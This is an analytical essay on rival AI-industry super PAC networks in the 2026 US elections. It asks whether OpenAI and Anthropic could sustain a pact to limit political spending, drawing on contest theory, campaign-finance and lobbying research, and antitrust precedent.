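The closest thing to a repeat in November was the race in North Carolina's 1st district. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary. Months later, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent. The two groups spent in different elections, though, and the money against Buckhout did not come from Public First.

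The two networks spent $59.2 million on primaries and the general election, about 36 percent of it ($21.3 million) on Bores. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of that $21.3 million, so at most $8.1 million of Public First's money offset it. The matched spending was therefore at most about $16 million, or 27 percent of the total. The rest was not offset by the rival network's spending in any race.

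The two networks' spending could still cancel out in Congress. If Leading the Future helps to elect 20 members who favour preemption and Public First helps to elect 20 who oppose it, their votes offset each other, even if the networks never spent in the same district. For that to happen, the money has to change who wins or how the winners vote, and in safe seats it can hardly change who wins. Sledge suggested that the aim may be to gain a few friends in Congress, since a handful of members can be enough to block a bill. The new members will not be sworn in until next January, so nobody can tell yet whether the spending worked.

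The Tech Oversight Project has collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and most do not treat AI as a campaign issue, according to researchers cited by the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The rival networks are therefore mostly promoting candidates on whatever subjects win votes, rather than trying to persuade voters of opposite views about AI. Any effect on AI policy depends on what those candidates do later.

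### Research on campaign spending

Political scientists have long struggled to measure the effects of campaign money, because donors give to candidates who are already likely to win, and candidates in trouble raise and spend more. Better studies avoid this problem by assigning spending at random or by finding places where it varied for reasons unrelated to the race.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combines 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to a random half of a list of voters, and researchers then survey both halves about whom they support. The best estimate of the average effect on general-election choices was zero. Kalla and Broockman found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day, but these faded. They also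 found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

Their finding is relevant to the AI networks because the networks spent about 86 percent of their money in primaries. In New York, two Democrats with similar views on AI were competing for voters who couldn't use party to choose between them, so advertising could plausibly have mattered. In South Carolina, most voters had a party preference that $4 million was unlikely to change. But most of the 49 experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, and super PACs spend heavily on television, so the finding of zero doesn't establish how much effect super PAC advertisements have.

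Evidence suggests that television advertising has real but limited effects. In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let Alan Gerber and three colleagues choose at random where and when about $2 million of its advertising would run. They published the results in 2011 as *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* Support for Perry rose strongly where the ads ran, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

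Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) comes closest to testing cancellation. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different numbers of presidential advertisements. They found that the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but that a candidate who advertised more than the opponent gained votes. A one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage raised its vote margin by about half a percentage point. If votes depend on the gap between the two sides' advertising, equal campaigns cancel out, and each side loses a little by cutting back alone. However, presidential candidates are far better known than Bores was, so the effect could be much larger in a House primary.

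Advocacy groups often present lost races as evidence on this question. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) counted $46 million of super PAC spending in New York City's 2025 primary and found that it failed in most of the competitive races where super PACs spent heavily. This tally has the same weakness as the November ones, since super PACs may have spent most where their candidates were weakest. Still, it suggests that outside money cannot easily save a candidate voters dislike.

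### Research on lobbying

Lobbying is even harder to study, because firms don't report what they asked for. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues got around this by interviewing more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly sampled issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. They worked out who was on each side, how much money and staff each side had, and what happened to the policy four years later.

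On about 60 percent of the issues, nothing had changed. A side's resources correlated only weakly with its success, whether the team counted lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, members or well-connected former officials on staff. Having allies inside the government, such as the White House or congressional leaders, mattered more.

The money may still have had an effect. The typical dispute had two sides, each usually a mix of rich and poor groups, so wealth was often fairly balanced. Baumgartner and colleagues also argued that existing policy reflects earlier victories by the powerful, who need only defend it. In their data, a well-funded group that spends heavily to keep a law unchanged looks much like one whose spending has no effect. On roughly a sixth of the issues, nobody organised against the lobbyists, so the spending could not have cancelled out.

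In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) fitted a contest model to data on all federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying. Kang estimated that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on a policy's chance of passing, yet earned an average return of over 130 percent.

Lobbying can barely change a policy's chances and still bring a high return because the stakes are so large. Suppose a policy is worth $500 million to a firm, and $3 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points. The expected gain is $7 million, a return of 133 percent. This makes it less likely that AI developers will conclude on their own that lobbying is pointless. However, Kang's estimate depends on the model being roughly right about how firms value each policy, and many more companies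 lobby on energy bills than on AI bills.

The best-known figure for the return on lobbying is much higher, at $220 for every dollar spent, or 22,000 percent. It comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, 2009), which studied a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The paper identified 93 firms that had lobbied for the provision. They spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion in tax.

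The calculation treats the whole saving as a result of lobbying, but Congress was already under pressure to pass a corporate tax bill because the World Trade Organization had ruled against an American export subsidy. Firms that didn't lobby could also use the lower rate. The figure is an average, so it doesn't show what one more dollar of lobbying would have earned. Still, the case is a useful contrast with a fight like preemption, because no rival industry had much reason to oppose the tax break and so nobody's spending offset the multinationals'.

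In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied something closer to a contest, American universities' lobbying for earmarks, which are grants that Congress writes into spending bills for particular recipients. Universities gained about nothing from lobbying unless a local member of Congress sat on one of the two appropriations committees, which write those bills. Those with a senator on the Senate committee gained an average of $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying, and those with a representative on the House committee gained $20 to $36. The returns to AI developers competing for government contracts may also depend on whom they already know.

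*Empirical Models of Lobbying* (2020), a review by Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, discusses a recurring difficulty in this literature. Firms lobby when they expect to benefit, so comparing firms that lobbied with firms that didn't mixes the effect of lobbying with the reasons for it. Nobody seems to have published a causal estimate for AI policy yet, so the evidence has to come from other industries. There, lobbying appears to have small effects on contested bills and larger ones when a group has well-placed allies or no opponents.

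### Cancelling, having no effect and backfiring

A network that spends heavily and gets nothing may be in one of three situations, and the difference between them is crucial for a pact. Its money may *cancel out*, because its ads win votes but its rival's ads win as many back. The money may have *no effect*, so the result would be the same if either side stayed out. Or it may *backfire*, so the network would do better by not spending it. Bores could have lost by 5,000 votes in any of these situations, and Sam Altman's remark that AI money in politics was clearly not working fits all three.

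| | The spending cancels out | The spending has no effect | The spending backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side spends, the other doesn't | The spender gains ground | Nothing changes | The spender loses ground |
| One side stops alone | It saves money but loses ground | It saves money | It saves money and gains ground |
| Do the rivals need a pact to stop? | Yes | No | No, and each would like its rival to carry on |

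Commentators often confuse whether a candidate won with whether the spending helped. The summary of the In These Times opinion piece *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* bases its case on the fact that the companies' candidates mostly lost. But a candidate who gained two points from the spending could still lose by six.

The answer seems to differ by kind of spending. Most of the election money went to candidates who were going to win anyway, so it had no effect on who won, although it may have bought goodwill. In the competitive November races, AI spending was small, and the swing between the parties was large enough to hide any effect it had. The New York primary is the most plausible case of cancellation, because both sides spent millions in the kind of election where advertising can persuade people. Lobbying on contested bills also seems likely to cancel out in part, given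 the weak link between resources and success that Baumgartner and colleagues found in their sample and the small effects that Kang found.

There is less evidence that the spending backfires, but there is some. Besides Bores's rise in the polls and the nickname in South Carolina, Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, won election to Utah's state senate after criticising AI super PACs and technology billionaires in his campaign. Sledge's sources think the networks held back in November because they had seen how unpopular the industry had become. If so, people with access to private polling thought their money could backfire. On the other hand, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in Blue Rose Research polling cited by Rogelberg, so few people were likely to choose a candidate because of who had paid for an advertisement. The networks may also have held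 back because they did not want to antagonise the party that was about to take over Congress.

If this reading is right, a pact in 2026 could have saved mainly the election money spent on Bores, which was $16 million counting only what the two networks matched and up to $27 million counting everything AI groups spent. Either network could have dropped most of its safe-seat spending without an agreement, unless it values the goodwill that spending earns. A pact would save more in 2028 if the networks opposed each other in more primaries.

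Better data could replace much of this guesswork. For lobbying, somebody could repeat Baumgartner and colleagues' interviews for the AI bills of 2025 and 2026, recording which firms supported and opposed each bill and its outcome. In the new Congress, researchers could compare the preemption votes of members who received AI money with those of similar members who received none, though they would have to allow for the networks' tendency to support people who already agreed with them. For elections, a network could run its advertisements in randomly chosen places, as the Perry campaign did in Texas, and poll voters both there and elsewhere. It would have to do this both where its rival was advertising and where it was not, to tell whether the two sides' advertisements cancel out or simply have no effect. Networks probably have tracking polls from New York that would show whether support for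 Bores moved when each side's advertisements began, but neither side has much to gain from publishing them if they show that its donors' money was wasted.

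## Could rival firms keep a promise to spend less?

In the two-firm contest, a firm gains by breaking a spending pact whatever its rival does. But that contest happens only once, while OpenAI and Anthropic face each other over one bill after another. If one breaks a pact this year, the other can raise its own spending again next year.

### How retaliation can sustain a pact

Rivals may keep an agreement if one breach would make them all return to open rivalry for good. Friedman (1971) studied this threat in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, where each player keeps its promise as long as everyone else has. Fudenberg and Maskin name the paper as an exception to most early work on endlessly repeated games, which gave the distant future as much weight as the present. Boudreau and Shunda (2015) apply the same threat to contests, including lobbying, in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated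 Contests with Noise*.

Suppose the $100 million prize comes up again in every round, and the two firms agree to a cap of $4 million each. While both keep to it, each wins half the time and nets $46 million a round. A firm that cheats does best by spending $16 million, which lets it win 80 percent of the time and net $64 million. From the next round on, both firms spend $25 million and net $25 million each. Cheating therefore gains the firm $18 million once and loses it $21 million in every later round.

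Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a firm values the next round compared with this one. The pact holds if

46/(1 − δ) ≥ 64 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (64 − 46)/(64 − 25) ≈ 0.46.

A firm keeps its promise if a dollar in the next round is worth at least 46 cents to it now. Boudreau and Shunda point out that this value, the discount factor, can also represent how likely the firm thinks a next round is.

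If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheater collects $64 million twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold rises to the square root of 0.46, or 0.68. The table shows how both thresholds change with the cap. Sums are in millions of dollars.

| Cap on each firm | Net per round if both keep to it | Net in a round of cheating | Discount factor needed, rival notices after one round | Discount factor needed, rival notices after two |
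|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | almost 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 46 | 64 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

A ban is again the hardest promise to keep. A cap of $9 million is much easier to keep and still leaves each firm $16 million a round better off than it would be under open rivalry. Firms that doubt each other would do better to start with a loose cap than with a ban.

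A cap fixed in dollars gets harder to keep as the prize grows. If the prize were $1 billion and the cap stayed at $4 million, the threshold would rise from 0.46 to 0.61.

A pact is also harder to keep when the firms have unequal stakes. Suppose both developers halve their spending on the earlier bill, which was worth $100 million to one and $40 million to the other. The firm with more at stake keeps the promise at any discount factor above 0.19, but the other keeps it only above 0.38. Two firms with equal stakes would both keep it above 0.26.

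A threat to retaliate "for good" is not entirely believable, because retaliating hurts the firm that does it as much as the cheater, and both would gain by returning to the pact. Shorter punishments can also work. With the $4 million cap, two rounds of full spending followed by a return to the pact are enough to deter cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.55. A single round requires a discount factor of at least 0.86.

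Theorists disagree about whether a pact is easier or harder to keep when money has little effect on policy. Boudreau and Shunda find that it is easier when chance plays a larger part, because a cheater gains less. They also report that Shaffer and Shogren (2008) found the opposite, because in that model firms spend so little without a pact that returning to open rivalry is a weak threat. With the earlier r of 0.2, where spending twice as much as a rival wins only 53 percent of the time, two firms in that model would need a discount factor of at least 0.91 to keep a complete ban. The results differ mainly because Shaffer and Shogren assume that any sum wins against a rival that spends nothing. Congress does not work that way, so Boudreau and Shunda's model seems closer to the case of AI.

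Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Indefinitely repeated contests*, people spent less when they expected a contest to go on for longer. They also spent less when the number of rounds was uncertain than when it was fixed, even though the expected length was the same. But the effect of a longer horizon weakened as the players gained experience, so it may be weaker among experienced lobbyists.

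### What rivals can see, and how soon

A firm can retaliate only against spending it knows about. Registered lobbying is the easiest to watch, because reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. Super PACs must report advertising for or against candidates within a day or two, but they disclose their donors more slowly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that second-quarter 2026 filings showed Leading the Future with $31.5 million left after moving $10 million to each of its two party arms. Public First's Democratic arm had received nearly $10 million from the network's nonprofit. Rivals could learn this from the filings in July, after Bores had already lost.

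Nonprofits are much harder to track. According to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation (Koltai, 2026), Public First Action can keep both its donors and its payments private. Its gifts become visible only when its super PACs report receiving them, and those came to $24.3 million. The group said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, so at least $55 million is unaccounted for, though some of that may be unspent. Leading the Future gave $5 million to a similar arm, Build American AI, according to NOTUS. Such groups file public tax returns, but those for 2026 could arrive as late as November 2027 and would not name the donors.

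If a firm cheats through a channel like this and its rival has only a one-in-four chance of finding out in each round, the discount factor needed for the $4 million cap rises from 0.46 to 0.77. If the chance is one in ten, it rises to 0.90.

A firm probably could not tell quickly from its own defeats that its rival was cheating. An honest firm beats an equal rival half the time, so it wins three bills in a row about one time in eight, while a cheater does so about half the time. A firm that retaliated after three straight losses would catch many cheaters, but it would also punish many honest rivals and end pacts that were working.

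### Hiding the money

Sledge reported in October 2026 that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, the shell companies in Campaign Legal Center's complaint. Routing money this way mostly wouldn't get around a cap. The network's Republican arm paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group and its Democratic arm paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered on the same day and list mail centres as their locations. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal.

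The super PACs reported these payments, so a rival can still add them up and compare the total with a cap, but it can't see what the money bought. That would make it harder to check a pact that restricted how the networks spent their money, for example by ruling out polling or work by certain consultants.

To get around a cap on total spending, a firm would have to hide where its money comes from. Cases from 2026, none involving an AI group, show how easy that is. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that a cluster of Democratic super PACs took at least $26 million from a nonprofit that had formed only weeks earlier and does not have to name its donors. The Intercept (2026) found a seven-month-old group with no record in Michigan politics buying $5 million of television advertising in a Senate primary there. Another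 group had existed for less than three weeks when it reported spending $2.4 million, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026). An AI donor could use the same methods.

Firms can't count on a public regulator either. The Federal Election Commission is down to two members, too few to act, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) reports that by December the commission had gone 19 months without enough members to meet about possible violations, and that it will probably dismiss dozens of complaints.

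### People a company cannot bind

Even if a company kept a promise to spend less, it could not guarantee that its staff would do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's bipartisan super PAC in the second quarter, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million in total, according to Axios. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while money from Greg Brockman, the company's president, helped pay for the attacks on him.

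Employee donations would make breaches hard to identify. If Anthropic's staff gave heavily to Public First the month after the company signed a pact, OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were acting on their own beliefs or on the company's behalf. Anthropic could not forbid the donations, because California law bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. It could only promise not to encourage or reimburse the donations.

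Investors pose the same problem with larger sums, because a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Andreessen and Horowitz. Their gifts in early 2026 brought Leading the Future's balance to over $51 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). In the earlier three-firm example, when two firms limited their spending and the third did not, the two gained only $1.4 million each. Either could have made another $2.5 million by breaking the pact for one round, so the pact would need a discount factor of at least 0.65 to hold.

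Including the outsiders would remove that problem, but a larger agreement is harder to sustain. With a complete ban in the lottery contest, n firms need a discount factor of at least n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two firms and 0.83 for five. The threshold rises because a cheater takes the whole prize from more rivals and each firm's share of the savings is smaller.

The industry side has few large donors. Koltai traces $125 million of Leading the Future's funding to the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Those four people could commit their own money and the firm's. If they, Anthropic and Amodei all signed a pact, it would cover most of the money outsiders can trace, but not the gifts Public First Action has kept private.

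### If the next few years decide everything

The threat of retaliation is weak if the firms think the important rules will soon be settled. Campaign Legal Center observes that corporations spend most heavily when lawmakers are about to make major decisions, and it sees this as such a time for AI. Many people in the industry also expect AI to change the world within a few years. A firm that believes the rules written by 2028 will be permanent has little reason to fear a rival's retaliation in 2030.

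Whether a firm would keep a pact depends partly on how long each round lasts. Suppose a firm discounts money by 10 percent a year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each quarter that AI policy will be settled for good. For lobbying, where a round can be a quarter, its discount factor is about 0.88, well above the 0.68 it needs even if breaches take two rounds to notice. For elections, where a round lasts two years, its discount factor is only about 0.36, too low to sustain the $4 million cap. This firm could therefore keep a pact on lobbying but break one on elections.

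An unusually important bill has a similar effect. Suppose the prize is $300 million this round and will return to $100 million afterwards. A firm that cheats on the $4 million cap now gains $89 million instead of $18 million, while the later punishment is no worse than before, so the discount factor needed to sustain the pact rises to 0.81. A national bill that settled preemption would be one example, and the pact would be most likely to break when the firms were spending the most. A pact could allow for this by raising the cap for named bills.

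A known end date would be worse still. In the final round nobody fears retaliation, so everyone cheats. Expecting this, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first round (Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel, 2017). A pact that expired on a fixed date might cause this, though a vague belief that AI policy will be settled soon doesn't. It would be safer for the pact to renew automatically until someone gave notice.

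### Making the promise binding

If firms can't rely on retaliation to deter cheating, the simplest alternative is a penalty paid to charity. Each firm would deposit more than $18 million with a third party, which would give the money to a charity if the firm exceeded the $4 million cap. Cheating would then lose money even in a single round, so the pact would hold even if the firms believed there was no next round. Someone other than the firm would have to choose the charity, or the penalty would partly be a gift the firm wanted to make anyway.

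To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be at least $5.25 for each dollar over the cap, because at the cap one more dollar of spending raises a firm's expected winnings by $6.25. A penalty of 50 cents on the dollar, the rate that two Massachusetts Senate candidates agreed on in the People's Pledge of 2012, would only cut a cheating firm's most profitable spending from $16 million to about $12 million.

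Penalties could also restrain people who never signed the agreement. Sitaraman, in *Contracting Around Citizens United* (2014), argues that opposing campaigns can hold back outside groups with a self-enforcing private contract. If a candidate has to pay whenever a friendly group advertises, a group that wants to help the candidate will stay out. Similarly, OpenAI could agree to pay whenever Leading the Future attacked a candidate, which would give the network's donors a reason to stop if they cared about the company. But Andreessen and Horowitz have many other investments and might not mind costing OpenAI a few million dollars.

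A penalty doesn't make a breach easier to detect. If a rival has only a one-in-four chance of discovering one, the deposit has to be four times as large, at least $72 million.

Firms could also sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed, so that nobody has to cut spending alone. The number of signatures required matters. Suppose three firms are competing for $100 million, and the pledge caps spending at $4 million each. If it takes effect with two signatures, the third firm does best to stay out, since it would net $51 million against two restrained rivals. The two signatories would net $10.1 million each, less than the $11.1 million they make with no pact. With all three signatures required, each firm nets $29.3 million if they all sign and $11.1 million if any refuses. All three should therefore sign, but any one of them could block the deal out of conviction or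 to extract better terms. Once the pledge is in force, each firm is as tempted to cheat as under any other pact.

A neutral accounting firm could solve the detection problem by inspecting each signatory's payments to lobbyists, trade associations and nonprofits, and telling the others only whether that signatory had stayed under the cap. This would catch most cases of a company moving its own spending into other channels, including gifts to nonprofits that public filings miss. If audits cut the time it takes to discover a breach from two rounds to one, the discount factor needed to sustain a $4 million cap would fall from 0.68 to 0.46. An auditor could also check whether Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action met its condition that they not influence elections, but only if the nonprofit opened its books.

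Companies already accept some scrutiny of this kind. The Center for Political Accountability's *The Private Ordering Route To Campaign Finance Reform* describes research by Robert Yablon, a law professor, showing that voluntary disclosure of political spending is becoming normal among the large American companies in the S&P 500. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards stock market listings, which may bring similar pressure from shareholders. But disclosing spending is a smaller concession than capping it, and an auditor of company accounts would not see gifts from investors or personal gifts from executives.

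### Matched giving

Donors on opposite sides could also agree to redirect their money. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and the other $1,000 to a gun control group. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out. Both agree to give to Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, instead, because each would prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side of the gun debate.

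The trade can work even if the donors disagree about how effective their gifts are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, so that the two political gifts together are equivalent to giving their own side $500. Each should still accept the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

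Ord also thinks unequal gifts are no obstacle. If one donor planned to give $10,000 and the other $1,000, each could redirect $1,000, leaving $9,000 for the first donor's cause. This trade is fair if the result depends on the gap between the two sides' spending. If it depends on their shares of spending, as in the lottery contest, the trade cuts the smaller side's chance of winning from 9 percent to zero. In the New York primary, redirecting $8.1 million from each network would have left Public First about $5 million to spend and Leading the Future nothing. Donors with unequal budgets should redirect equal percentages instead.

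Ord's two colleagues could trust each other, but AI donors would need a more formal arrangement. In 2012, a company named Repledge proposed one for presidential campaigns. Supporters of opposing candidates would pledge money on its website and name a charity. If candidate X attracted $1,000 in pledges and candidate Y $700, then $700 from each side would go to the donors' charities, and the remaining $300 to X. A payment processor would put a hold on each donor's credit card at the time of the pledge, and donors could not withdraw, so neither side would have to trust the other to pay.

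The Federal Election Commission did not get the four votes needed to approve the plan that year. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), drafts by the commission's lawyers had objected that a corporation would be helping people contribute to candidates and that the scheme was essentially an elaborate fundraising device. The commission approved the same plan three years later in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). It reasoned that a pledge is a conditional promise, and so not yet a contribution, and that Repledge was serving donors for a fee, not the campaigns. It also noted that the company would treat both candidates alike, fix the matching rule in advance, and tell donors and recipients how much went where so that they could check the matching.

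Matched giving solves the problem of who pays first and needs no later rounds. But it can't stop a donor from sending $10 million to charity through the platform and another $10 million to a super PAC the next day. *Counterfactual Trust* (jefftk, 2014) discusses trust in trades like Ord's, beginning with whether the other party will do what it promised. Its title points to a subtler worry, whether the other party would have acted differently without the trade. Matched giving invites bluffing of this kind. A billionaire who already planned to give $10 million to a hospital could pledge it against a rival's political gift, and so remove $10 million from the other side without changing their own plans. Matching donors' money only after it has reached a super PAC would make bluffing harder, since by then the donor could no longer give it to a hospital.

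Repledge's version would not work for the AI networks anyway. It was open only to individuals giving within the legal limits on gifts to candidates, and it excluded corporate money, political action committees, federal contractors and lobbyists. The 2015 opinion protects only arrangements that are the same in every important respect, so a scheme for super PAC donors would probably need a new opinion, which the commission cannot issue while it has only two members.

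## Would antitrust law allow the agreement?

Written terms, audits and penalties would make a spending pact easier to keep, but they would also make it a formal contract between competitors, which US judges tend to view with suspicion. No court seems to have ruled on an agreement among rival companies to limit their influence spending, so any answer has to draw on cases about other questions.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

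Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so in 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the section covers only unreasonable restraints. Courts use two main tests to identify unreasonable restraints, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) summarises both for AI companies.

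Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal without examining its effect on the market. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and agreements to limit output, because these rarely do any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, and most plaintiffs fail to do so. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants can point to a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can respond that they could have achieved it in a less harmful way.

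The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison for executives. Anyone whose business suffers from a violation can also sue for three times the loss.

Both tests require an agreement. If OpenAI cut its lobbying and Anthropic noticed and cut its own, neither would break the law, even if each had hoped the other would do so. The threat of retaliation can therefore legally keep spending down, as long as the firms never discuss it. But they would have to guess how much spending their rivals would tolerate. A pledge that takes effect once enough rivals have signed, by contrast, is plainly an agreement.

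### Whom a pact could harm

The obvious market to examine is AI models. An agreement to limit influence spending would not change what a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude costs, how good the model is or when the next one comes out. Buyers might suffer if less lobbying led to a worse law, but they would have trouble proving it, and the legislature would have made the decision to pass that law.

A pact could more easily harm the people who sell influence services, such as lobbyists and television stations. Buyers who agree to pay less can break the law, just as sellers who agree to charge more can. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners who had agreed on the price they would pay beet farmers.

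*Law v. NCAA* (1998) is probably the closest precedent. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had capped the pay of one class of assistant coaches at $16,000 a year to save colleges money. A federal appeals court held that the cap broke section 1 and that cutting costs was not a valid defence by itself. The NCAA later paid $54.5 million to settle the coaches' claims. AI developers who defended a cap on lobbying as a way to save money would be making much the same argument.

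Unlike the coaches, who had almost nowhere else to work, lobbyists have plenty of other clients. The six firms Issue One counted accounted for less than 2 percent of the more than $4 billion that all clients spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Buyers with a share that small can hardly push down lobbyists' fees.

Even a successful suit by lobbyists might not cost the developers much. Suppose the agreement cut payments to outside lobbying firms by $10 million a year, and those firms normally kept a fifth of their fees as profit. The lobbying firms would lose $2 million a year in profit. Antitrust damages are tripled, so the developers would owe $6 million for each year of the agreement, less than the $10 million they saved.

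Courts are much warier of agreements to limit product advertising, because buyers use it to compare products. PolyGram and Warner, two record companies that were jointly releasing a 1998 concert by the Three Tenors, agreed not to discount or advertise their earlier Three Tenors albums for about ten weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found this unlawful, and an appeals court agreed in 2005. The big cigarette companies asked Congress for antitrust immunity before they would jointly stop advertising on television. A pact on influence spending should therefore not limit product advertising, though the line between the two is not always clear. For example, an advertisement explaining why Anthropic wants safety rules also presents Anthropic as a careful company to buy from.

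### The right to lobby together

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, allows competitors to lobby together even when they want to hurt a rival.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking. The firm disguised its material as the work of independent citizens' groups, and the campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics, that a representative government needs to hear what people want, and that a different reading would raise questions about the right to petition. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that it did not change the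 result.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the rule to lobbying executive branch officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had allegedly pressed the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, because small mines could not afford it. The Court said that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even if the aim is to eliminate competition.

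The Supreme Court limited the antitrust protection for petitioning in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). Large trucking companies had allegedly pooled money to oppose their rivals' applications for operating permits, regardless of merit. The Court held that the right to petition covers agencies and courts but doesn't protect a "sham", such as a string of baseless objections meant to keep rivals from being heard.

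*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association whose model electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. The association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote the proposal down. The Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability, even though governments routinely adopted the code, because the association was a private body with many members who had a financial stake in its decisions.

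OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a federal law, even one that would burden smaller developers. They would have less protection if they worked through an industry body to write a safety standard that excluded a competitor's product.

### A promise not to lobby

It is much less clear whether the doctrine also covers a joint promise to stay silent. *Noerr* protects attempts to persuade the government, and a firm that promises to say nothing is not trying to persuade anyone. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that they had only been trying to get a law changed. The Court answered that *Noerr* protects people when the harm to competition comes from the law they ask for, but not when it comes from the private agreement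 they use to get it. Any harm from a spending pact would also come directly from the private agreement, which makes the firms' position harder.

The best argument on the other side is that ordinary lobbying often involves promises to stay silent. Rivals who work out a compromise bill promise each other to support it and drop their own versions, and a joint campaign would make little sense without those promises. A court would probably protect such promises along with the campaign. A promise to keep quiet that isn't part of a joint proposal has a weaker claim to protection.

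In several cases, rivals agreed to stop opposing each other's dealings with the government. In *United States v. Singer Manufacturing Co.* (1963), the sewing machine maker Singer and a Swiss rival, Gegauf, had competing patent applications for a zigzag machine. They agreed not to do anything that might narrow each other's patent claims, and Singer then used the Swiss application to obtain a patent to use against Japanese imports. The Court held that they had conspired with an Italian firm to shut out Japanese competitors. Justice White agreed with the result, but would also have condemned Singer and Gegauf for settling a dispute in order to keep evidence from the Patent Office.

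In 2006 the Justice Department sued a hospital in Charleston, West Virginia. Hospitals there needed a state certificate to offer certain new services, and competitors could object. According to the department, the Charleston hospital used the threat of an objection to get a rival to promise not to seek approval for heart surgery at a location where the two would have competed. The hospital accepted a court order that ended the agreement.

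In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a drug company had paid makers of cheaper generic versions to drop their court challenges to its patent and stay off the market for years. The Supreme Court held that such settlements can break antitrust law and sent the case back to be judged under the rule of reason.

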